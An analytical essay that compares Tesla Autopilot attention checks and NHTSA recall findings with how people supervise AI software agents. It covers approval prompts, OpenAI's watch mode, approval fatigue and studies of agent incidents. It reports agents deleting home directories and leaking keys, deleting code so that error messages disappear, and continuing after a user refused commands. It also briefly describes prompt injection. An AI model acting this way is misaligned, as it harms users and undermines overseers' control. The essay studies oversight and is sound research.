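NHTSA could tell how the driver had responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second, and in 78%, the driver did not steer or steered only in the last second. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

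These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. By the standard of the car's own check, they were supervising it properly.

The figures show that a driver could pass Tesla's check and still miss a hazard that had been in view for ten seconds. The 82% is not an estimate of how many Autopilot users are inattentive, because the data cover only crashes and leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. The figures also don't show that the same people would have been safer without Autopilot, since distracted drivers also crash when they are steering for themselves.

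NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design as well as the drivers, partly because of how it compared with other carmakers' systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver with automation that would operate almost anywhere. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed, but Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" invited too much trust. The agency's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

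### Five changes

Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it was "not concurring with the agency's analysis" but would recall the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. It described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It had found nine warranty claims that might be related.

The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA later listed in a letter to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

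| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that the steering has switched off | An optional setting in which turning the wheel also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention requirements when approaching traffic controls, such as lights |
| Drivers stop attending as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
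| Drivers stop attending later in the drive | A one-week suspension after repeated failures |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

The suspension is the most severe of these, but a driver has to fail many times to get one. A driver can get a strike for an escalated alert or for frequent inattention warnings. After three strikes, the car forces Autopilot off, which is called a "strikeout". A suspension follows three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera, so taken literally, it requires at least nine strikes.

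The drivers in NHTSA's frontal crashes had mostly satisfied the check, so a penalty for failing it would do little to deter drivers like them. The rule on frequent warnings is more promising because it could catch a driver who answers every reminder promptly and then goes back to a phone, as drivers in the month-long Autopilot study learned to do. But NHTSA gives no number for "frequent" in its letter, and says a strike may also require other factors.

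None of the five changes, as NHTSA listed them, shortened the time between reminders in the middle of an ordinary highway drive. A driver who had been reading messages between reminders could probably keep doing so.

### Almost every car has the update

Software recalls reach cars quickly. Tesla had fixed 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by its first quarterly report, in May 2024, and 2,002,587 by July 2025. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as fixed, or 98.8%.

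The 98.8% completion rate is evidence that Tesla can deliver software, but it does not show whether the update changed what drivers do, which was its purpose. In many other recalls, a high completion rate is nearly enough to show that the problem is fixed, because a repair such as replacing a weak bolt with a stronger one removes the fault. Tesla's count also includes cars whose owners never turned on the optional setting, and the rate would have been the same if the update had contained only the larger text.

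### The follow-up inquiry

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. The table compares them with the crashes of the same types that NHTSA counted in the last year or so of its earlier review.

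| Type of crash | August 2022 to August 2023, before the recall | December 2023 to April 2024, cars with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 68 | 9 |
| Loss of grip | 92 | 6 |
| Steering switched off by accident | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 216 | 20 |

Someone defending the recall could cite the same 20 crashes that news reports treated as a sign it had failed. Before the recall there were roughly 17 such crashes a month, which would be about 75 over the four and a half months in which the 20 occurred. That looks like a fall of almost three-quarters.

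Neither reading is reliable, because the count of 20 crashes was preliminary, some cars got the update months after others, and crash reports can arrive late. The table also doesn't give the number of miles people drove on Autopilot in each period. The 20 crashes show only that the remedy did not eliminate any of the three types of crash.

NHTSA's other concerns did not depend on crash counts. Its test centre compared cars before and after the update and could not find any difference in when the warnings began. It tested the updated car with the cabin camera covered, which some press coverage left out, so the result does not rule out an effect from the camera. The car presumably fell back on measuring steering-wheel torque, and the timing of that older check seems not to have changed. This matters for the many recalled cars that have no cabin camera.

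In cars already on the road, the setting intended to make drivers notice that the automated steering had disengaged was off by default. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows activation, but NHTSA did not specify in its letter whether this made it stricter. NHTSA asked why Tesla had released two other updates separately from the recall. These were aimed at skidding on wet roads and at crashes in high-speed turn lanes.

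Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, quoted two academics who study automated driving. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thought Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy". Missy Cummings of George Mason University took NHTSA's letter as an encouraging sign that the agency's leadership now saw the problem. The agency could seek further changes, make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, or even have Autopilot disabled until Tesla fixed it.

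NHTSA has done none of these in public. It has published no closing notice for RQ24009, so the query appears to be still open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

### Monitoring since the recall

The inquiry excludes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), where Tesla has since made its most visible changes, most of which have loosened the checks. The company had already stopped requiring drivers to nudge the wheel regularly when the camera could see their eyes. In August 2025, it promised an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention", and two days later it promised fewer "nags". Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to Tesla about these statements and about the messages suggesting Full Self-Driving to drowsy drivers. She asked whether Tesla still stood by its manuals, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive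 at all times.

That December, a user of X asked Elon Musk whether drivers could text while using version 14.2.1. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts say texting while using the system is illegal. Adjusting attention checks to the level of danger is reasonable in principle, but a stationary car at night can make an empty road dangerous within seconds, and the automation may fail to detect it.

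Tesla has asked European regulators for exemptions from driver assistance rules. Two of these, described in Tesla's *Article 39*, would let the car skip prompting the driver to hold the wheel as long as the camera could monitor the driver. Another would let the car start a manoeuvre such as a lane change by itself even while warning the driver about inattention.

There is less evidence of tightening. *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD* (Jadhav, 2026) described code that could stop Full Self-Driving from starting unless the camera recognised an approved driver. That would stop a teenager who had borrowed the car from using the system, but an approved driver could still fall asleep. The official requirement to pay attention hasn't changed either. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described a Tesla advertisement that featured a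 93-year-old driver but still required attention to the road in its fine print.

NHTSA has opened other inquiries into Full Self-Driving. Claims Journal reported that one, begun in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and concerns traffic violations. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated another, covering 3.2 million cars, over crashes in fog and other poor visibility. According to Newsday, the agency was examining nine crashes in which the software had not alerted drivers soon enough for them to take control.

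These changes make the recall harder to evaluate. If crashes on Autopilot fell between 2023 and 2026, the cause could be the recall, a later update, better automatic braking, or drivers moving to Full Self-Driving.

### What a proper test would need

A fair test compares crash rates, so it needs miles as well as crashes. If cars with the stricter check had *c*₁ crashes in *m*₁ miles, and cars without it had *c*₀ crashes in *m*₀ miles, the ratio of the two rates is

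$$R = \frac{c_1/m_1}{c_0/m_0}$$

A ratio of 0.8 means 20% fewer crashes per mile. Because crashes are rare, chance alone can move this ratio a long way. A rough 95% range runs from *R* divided by *k* to *R* multiplied by *k*, where

$$k = e^{1.96\sqrt{1/c_1 + 1/c_0}}$$

With 9 frontal crashes after the recall and 68 before, *k* is about 2. Even if Tesla had supplied perfect mileage figures, and crashes per mile had fallen by a third, the true effect could have been anything from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of a third.

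A longer study could detect a large effect. If cars with and without the remedy drove equal mileage, a study would need about 50 frontal crashes among those without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the remedy halved such crashes. At 68 crashes a year, that would take about nine months. Detecting a 20% fall would require about 350 crashes, or roughly five years. NHTSA has therefore probably had enough time to find out whether the recall halved these crashes, provided Tesla gave it the mileage data, but not whether it prevented a fifth of them.

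NHTSA did ask Tesla for the right figures in a May 2024 letter. It requested separate weekly mileage totals for driving with Autopilot on and the remedy installed, with Autopilot on and no remedy, and with Autopilot off. It also requested the number of hands-on-wheel warnings, the dates of each car's strikes and suspensions, and any estimate Tesla had made of how many crashes the optional setting would prevent.

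Comparing cars with and without the update in the same week would remove differences in season and traffic. But cars that update late may differ from the rest, perhaps because their owners rarely drive. Tesla could have avoided this by choosing at random which cars got the update first. A random order would have delayed the safety fix for some cars, but for no more than the actual rollout did, which left more than 200,000 still waiting in May 2024.

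A trial of only a few weeks would produce too few crashes to analyze, so Tesla would have to count something more frequent instead, such as automatic emergency braking. Braking events would be a reasonable early measure, though they would still need checking against crashes later.

The test should also include miles driven with Autopilot off. If the new penalties suspend the least attentive drivers from Autopilot, and those drivers crash just as often while steering for themselves, the crash rate on Autopilot would fall without making anyone safer. Some irritated drivers might also stop using Autopilot, which would change the mix of people and roads in its crash figures. Comparing all crashes in cars with the update to all crashes in cars without it avoids both problems, but makes any effect harder to detect because most miles may not involve Autopilot.

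### Crashes that nobody counts

Even good mileage figures would help little if many crashes went unreported. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash qualifies if, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates or a vehicle needs towing.

The NTSB found that Tesla had submitted 2,439 of these reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total. Ford had submitted 35, and nine carmakers had each submitted fewer than ten. Tesla's cars may crash more often when automation is on, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. More than half of 2023 models from a group of other large carmakers could steer and control their speed at the same time.

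A better explanation is that Tesla is more likely to find out about its crashes. Its cars transmit data wirelessly, which was the source of 83% of its reports. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had inflated, and Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it. The NTSB concluded that the national database probably misses many crashes. Ranking carmakers by their number of reports would therefore penalise the company with the best information.

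Tesla's own information also has gaps. NHTSA found that the company mostly receives data when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and only if the car has a signal and a working antenna. Airbags inflate in 18% of the crashes that US police record, so Tesla may never hear of the rest.

The public sees even less, because Tesla redacts the details of its reports as confidential business information. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a recent crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla confirmed in its report that driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details. An outside researcher could count that crash but could not find out whether the driver had received a warning.

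### The crash rates that do exist

Jessica Cicchino's 2024 IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars avoids some of these problems. It compared whole cars with and without partial automation, allowed for differences in headlights and visibility, and found no safety benefit from the automation.

Comparing whole cars in this way prevents drivers' choices about when to switch the automation on from biasing the result, but averaging over all miles can hide a real effect. If drivers used the automation for 10% of their miles and it halved their crashes on those miles, their total would fall by only about 5%. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one. It also tests automation rather than attention checks, although the same method could compare two versions of a check.

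Tesla's figures are far more favourable. In its response to the recall, quoted in EV InFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*, the company cited one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in late 2022 and one per 1.4 million without it. Different roads could account for much of that gap. In a hypothetical case, cars crash once per 4 million miles on highways and once per million elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 95% of Autopilot miles and 30% of other miles are on highways, drivers will crash once per 3.5 million miles with Autopilot and once per 1.3 million without it. Autopilot would appear almost three times as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

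Tesla has made even larger claims for Full Self-Driving, including a chart showing "85% less crashes". Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised several objections in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They wrote that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are more common, and its fairly new cars with the much older average American car. They also objected that Tesla counted a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the system had been on in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds.

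The first two objections are serious because both errors make Tesla look better. The third is less damaging, because Tesla's five-second rule still counts a crash if the driver grabs the wheel a second before impact, and some drivers who took over 25 seconds earlier crashed for unrelated reasons. However, NHTSA studied in detail 55 crashes in which the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. Only 43 happened within five seconds of the cancellation, so Tesla's rule could miss up to 12.

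The senators also complained that NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how many miles their cars drive. Without mileage data, outsiders cannot calculate any company's crash rate, even to confirm that its record is as good as it claims.

In its European application, Tesla more fairly compares Full Self-Driving with people driving Teslas manually with the same active safety features. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that the results are not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". If drivers switch the system off in heavy rain, for example, the riskiest miles would count as manual driving.

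The application's record of no collisions caused by the system in 793,000 miles of European testing is weak evidence that the system is safe. At Tesla's own 2022 crash rate for driving without Autopilot, a driver would have a better than even chance of covering that distance without a crash.

These figures also don't isolate the effect of monitoring the driver. Tesla describes monitoring as one of the pillars of the system's safety, but it compares supervised automation with manual driving rather than strict checks with lenient ones. Its most direct evidence about attention is that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes followed a driver-monitoring warning within seven seconds, which it takes as a sign of "high driver attentiveness". That is still almost 13 million lane changes, and the percentage depends on how readily the car gives a warning. The same drivers would have had a higher percentage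 with a stricter camera and 0% in a car that didn't monitor them.

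## How supervising a software agent differs from supervising a car

Each part of a driver attention check has a rough counterpart in supervising a software agent, but some counterparts are closer than others.

| In a car | With a software agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nudging the wheel | Clicking "approve" | The click also sets off the action |
| Gaze on the road | An active window, or time spent on a change before approving it | Neither measures where the user is looking |
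| Road hazard | Harmful command | The command may look routine |
| Slowing to a stop | Pausing before the next action | The pause is usually safe |
| Lockout | Loss of automatic approval | The agent keeps working and sends more prompts |

Clicking to approve an agent's action without thinking can erase a database. A driver's absent-minded nudge of the wheel only restarts the attention timer. Designers of software agents therefore have good reason to be stricter about approval clicks than carmakers were about steering torque.

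The time a user spends on a change reveals inattention more reliably than it confirms attention. A programmer who approves 300 changed lines after two seconds can't have read them, but one who approves them after five minutes may have been away from the screen. Even time spent looking at the code can mislead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

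The last pair is the weakest. A lockout makes the driver steer, which requires watching the road. Taking away automatic approval makes the agent ask before each action, so a user who has just shown that they don't read prompts gets more of them. Making the user type the next few commands by hand would be closer to a lockout, though few people would put up with it for long.

### OpenAI's watch mode

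The closest equivalent to a driver attention check is "watch mode", which OpenAI built for its web-browsing agents. Operator, which used websites through screenshots and a virtual mouse and keyboard, launched with it in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent paused on certain websites, such as email services, whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The user then saw a warning with the site's name, a note that the site handled sensitive data, and two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

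Watch mode reset when the user came back to the page. It needed no escalation, because its first response to inattention was already a complete stop. OpenAI did not specify in the system card how long a user could sit still before the agent paused.

Watch mode worked more like a steering-torque check than a gaze camera. It could detect that the user had switched to another page, but not that the user was reading a phone with the right page open. An occasional mouse movement would presumably have counted as attention.

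OpenAI kept watch mode when it gave Operator a newer model in May 2025, and included it in Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, that July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a stricter version that stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent had entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account. This was partly a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a web page or other content it reads. Leaving watch mode on makes sense because an agent that has read the user's email could be tricked into leaking it later on a harmless-looking site. OpenAI also put watch mode in its Atlas browser, where the user had to keep the agent's tab active.

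Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, thought that letting agents work on logged-in sites left too many security decisions to users, which he called an "unfair burden". OpenAI's published tests don't show whether watch mode eased that burden. The ChatGPT agent system card reports that the agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time when it should have, but includes no test of whether watch mode helped anyone catch a mistake.

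Watch mode no longer appears to be in use. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still lists it as a safeguard but opens with a notice that the product is no longer available. Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI replaced both with ChatGPT Work, introduced on 9 July 2026, whose cloud browser does nearly the opposite of watch mode. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a user can start a task and then close the computer while the agent carries on. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, for example before making a payment. The page does not mention watch mode, even though Notebookcheck reported that the cloud browser has handled websites that require a login since 25 August.

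OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a separate browser in which the user and ChatGPT can see the same page. This shared view allows the user to supervise ChatGPT but does not by itself require them to watch.

OpenAI had hinted at the change a year earlier in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), where it said it expected to keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. It also said users would get a phone notification when a task was done, which is mainly useful to someone who has stopped watching.

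### An agent can usually wait

Attention checks are more useful for agents than for cars because an agent can usually pause safely. A car at 75 mph can't safely stop every time its driver looks away, so carmakers start with a reminder. Stopping an agent when its user has left usually only delays the work, so a designer can make stopping the first response and tolerate more false alarms. But an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both incomplete, so it should finish any steps that belong together before pausing.

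However, the pause has to come before the harmful action, because a command can delete thousands of files in less time than a driver needs to move a foot to the brake. A user who watches an agent work without approval prompts may see the mistake and still be too late to stop it. Checking that the user is watching therefore adds little unless the agent also waits for an answer.

The benefit of having an agent wait for the user depends on what the user does during the pause. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five, including an email to the wrong person, were harder to undo or possibly severe. OpenAI then tested a version that asked for confirmation before risky actions. On 607 other tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes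 by about 90%.

That estimate seems to assume a nearly perfect user. If the agent asks before a fraction *r* of harmful actions, and the user catches a fraction *p* of the ones they are asked about, the share that gets through is

$$1 - rp$$

With *r* at 0.92, 8% of the harmful actions get through if the user catches everything, and 54% get through if the user catches half. Of Operator's five more serious mistakes per 100 tasks, that would be 0.4 and 2.7. An attention check is meant to raise *p*, and OpenAI did not report a value for *p*.

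Stepping in is also less final with an agent, because refusing a command stops only that command, whereas braking hard enough stops the car. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while fixing a bug. Eventually the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. It may have, since agents often find a legitimate alternative. But a user can pay close attention and make the right decision without preventing the harm, which makes an attention check less valuable.

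### Harmful commands that look routine

Most of the hazards in the car crashes were visible to anyone who looked, but a software agent's approval prompt may not reveal a hazard even to a user who reads every word.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to build a project, which means turning its source code into a working program. One of the project's outside packages contains a malicious script that copies the user's private login key. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, which the user may have typed hundreds of times. In one real report, the command ran a setup script, and approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

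Other commands are dangerous in ways an expert could spot. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~), which is also shorthand for the user's home directory. Because the agent did not mark the tilde as an ordinary character, the command deleted the home directory. An attention check might have helped if the user knew what a bare tilde meant.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) were issues filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 agent products, with Claude Code and Codex accounting for more than half. In 158 reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. In another 49, someone had demonstrated an attack, and the remaining 83 described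 a weakness with no demonstrated impact.

The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define a set of causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes.

| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The software that runs the agent's commands | 218 |
| The AI model | 168 |
| User review | 105 |
| – Automatic approval | 80 |
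| – Uninformative prompt | 31 |

User review was therefore a factor in 36% of the reports, but an attention check would have done little about most of them. In the 80 cases of automatic approval, the agent was running in a mode that let it act without asking, which programmers call "YOLO mode". There was no prompt to ignore. In the 31 with an uninformative prompt, reading more carefully might not have revealed the problem. (Six reports must involve both, since the two figures add up to 111.)

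An attention check is best suited to catching users who approve a clear prompt without reading it. The researchers have no category for this failure, but that doesn't mean it is rare. Someone who files a complaint about a coding agent has little reason to mention that they clicked "approve" while answering email, and a log of the approval would look the same whether or not they had read the prompt.

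Like the videos of sleeping Tesla drivers, the collection can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs, and it overrepresents accidents dramatic enough to post about. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything. This is plausible, but the reports are better evidence that users had turned the prompts off than of why they did so.

Approval prompts can also lead users to grant more permission than they intend. In one example, a user asked Codex to change a single word in a file, and Codex asked to run a dense script of several commands. The user chose an option that approved the script and stopped Codex from asking about that kind of edit again. In a car, a driver who nudges the steering wheel in response to an attention check does not turn off later checks.

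### Looking away is the point

Looking away is misuse in a partly automated car, but it is often the intended way to use a software agent, because the main benefit is the time saved. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent "defeats the point of being faster" if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Checks on presence, such as watch mode, are therefore much less useful for agents, because the more reliably they keep the user at the screen, the less benefit the agent provides.

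Salerno and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on what users do instead. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents, nine of them in Sweden, and then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. After a screening question, 107 of the 115 answered the questions on permissions, which allowed more than one answer.

| What the practitioners reported | Share of 107 |
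|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Sometimes reduce or skip review of the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |

These figures probably overstate how careful the respondents are. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, many more than the 47.7% who said they read the requests carefully. Both figures are self-reported, and the researchers had no logs or recordings to check them against. They recruited through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions. They also can't compare agent products, because the survey was too short to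 collect the necessary background.

Still, the respondents' habits sound more sensible than those of the drivers who learned Autopilot's timer. Most respondents look more closely at requests that could do more damage. A driver can't focus on the riskiest moments as easily, because a stationary car may appear on any stretch of road. This difference gives an agent's designer a reason to check the supervisor's attention on a few risky actions instead of at regular intervals.

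Deadlines can override such habits. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work, deciding "I'm not going to read anything", and delivering the code after it passed a test.

Several agents at once make the problem worse. Suppose each agent works for *g* seconds before it needs an answer, and a proper review takes the user *s* seconds. Even if the requests arrive perfectly spaced, the user will be reviewing continuously once the number of agents reaches

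$$N = 1 + \frac{g}{s}$$

If an agent works for two minutes between requests and each review takes 20 seconds, one person reviewing full time can keep up with at most seven agents. If the agents become twice as fast, the limit drops to four. A user who keeps all seven would have to cut each review to 10 seconds so that no agent has to wait.

Unlike a moving car, an agent can safely wait for an overloaded user. But users will notice the delay and usually won't see the benefit of a careful review, so many will probably review faster. A presence check wouldn't detect this, because the user is still at the desk and answering. With three agents on sensitive sites, watch mode would also have kept two paused at any time, because only one page can be in front of the user at once.

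Some evidence suggests that agents already produce work faster than people can review it, although nobody seems to have measured the gap. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft in which developers who adopted coding agents completed more code changes, and another study in which changes co-written with AI were accepted faster and had fewer recorded reviews than changes written by people alone. The second result could mean that reviewers were less careful or that the changes were simpler. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of agents can fail.

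Some of an agent's work is also hard to follow, even for a user who has time. Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, which run in parallel. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to see what these subagents were doing or what instructions they had.

### Damage that surfaces later

A driver knows at once that a car has crashed, but an agent's mistake may stay hidden for days. In one of its five more serious errors, Operator set a medication reminder for the wrong date, which the user might not have discovered until the dose was late. Coding agents can remove an error message by deleting the code that produced it, which at first looks like a successful repair.

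In the file-damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% never (figures are rounded). The true share who notice immediately is probably lower, because people who never notice a problem don't report it. The cases that users never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved an agent silently leaking passwords or keys.

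A check at the moment of approval is less useful when mistakes take time to show, because the user gets little feedback. A driver who looks up to find the car drifting out of its lane has a reason to look up sooner next time. A programmer who approves a bad change without reading it may see nothing go wrong all week and conclude that reading is unnecessary.

The same delay can also let a user find a mistake in a later review and reverse it before the harm spreads, a chance drivers rarely get. In the survey, 73.9% of all 115 respondents said they manually reviewed an agent's changes. For work that can be undone, checking that someone has reviewed the finished result may therefore be more useful than checking that they watched each step.

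Whether the second chance would help depends on what the agent damaged. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could judge recovery, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved a permanent loss. A leaked password or a deleted file with no backup is a permanent loss, however soon the user notices.

### The missing link between attention and harm

No field study has yet shown that agent users who pay closer attention suffer less harm. Zhong and colleagues studied harm, and Salerno and colleagues asked about attention, but neither study measured both.

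An often-quoted figure is that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts. This rate is informative about how well they supervise only alongside the share of requests that deserved a refusal. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 99% of them.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on an automated reviewer and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked fewer of the agent's oversteps than either alternative. Most of the oversteps went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Many of the people who could write rules set most of them to "ask", which sent the decisions back to themselves. This is good evidence that people approve things they should refuse, but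 the participants had no files of their own to lose, and the result doesn't show whether they failed to read the requests or read and misjudged them.

Companies that make agents could study whether slower approvals prevent damage in real use, since their software can record how long a user took to answer each prompt. Simply comparing fast and slow approvals would be misleading, because most users say they slow down for deletions and other risky requests. Slow approvals would therefore probably precede more damage than fast ones, even if slowing down helped. A fair comparison needs requests of equal risk, which is one reason to use planted errors.

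## Choosing when to interrupt an agent's user and what to ask

The designer of an attention check for a software agent has to choose when and how often the agent interrupts its user, what it asks, and how to tell whether the answers mean anything. Unlike a car, an agent doesn't have to rely on a timer, because its software has access to each command before running it.

### Timed checks and risky actions

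Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an hour, and four of them could do serious damage. If the user reviews one action every ten minutes, they see six of the 200, so each dangerous action has a 3% chance of being reviewed. Asking the user before every deletion, payment and change to a live system could cover all four with fewer interruptions.

This works only if the designer can say which actions are dangerous, and reviewers may disagree about that. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used AI models to simulate three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, who each labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but a team would be wise to write its own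 list of actions that need approval.

Checks tied to single actions can miss harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps, such as an agent gradually rewriting part of a program that nobody asked it to touch. Checks at timed intervals could catch this, but a review at the end of each unit of work is probably better, because the user can judge related changes together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend such batch reviews in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Users do seem to engage more with larger decisions, but this is weak evidence that they supervise better, since a plan gives them much more to disagree with.

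Reviewing an agent's finished code does not replace checking its actions, because a leaked password leaves no trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some type of action without a close look.

### How many prompts a person can read

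Turan's paper contains a simple model of approval fatigue. Software gives each action a risk score, and the agent asks the user about every action that scores above some threshold. If users never tired, asking about everything would be safest. Turan assumes instead that the chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many requests the user has already reviewed:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

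Here *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the user's capacity, the number they can review before fatigue sets in. With a capacity of 25, the user catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, 60% of those around the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this formula to the 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult to judge, and varied the threshold.

| User's capacity | Share of actions to ask about for the best result | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
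|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking the user about every action is less safe than asking about fewer. The extra prompts cover more of the dangerous actions, but they also tire the user before some of those actions come up.

This is a simulation on scored data, not a study of people. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue, so it shows only what would happen if users tired this way. In the formula, the reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers, whereas a half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's observers.

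The closest human evidence comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

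The decline fits Turan's model, but the starting point does not, since the testers were missing five in six dangerous commands while they were still fresh. Some of the decline may also be a selection effect, because people who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer. Real users may do better, but they would have to do much better for approval prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

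People doing other kinds of inspection can also work for long periods without tiring. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed 22 airport screeners who checked X-ray images of bags for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate held steady when the workload was low or average, and fell over time only when it was high and they sped up. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that radiologists mostly improved over a session of reading mammograms, perhaps because they could look at each image for as long as they needed. An agent's user can also take their time over an approval prompt, so the pressure to answer quickly may matter more than the number of prompts. But finding faults is the whole job for screeners and radiologists, while an agent's user usually wants to get back to something else.

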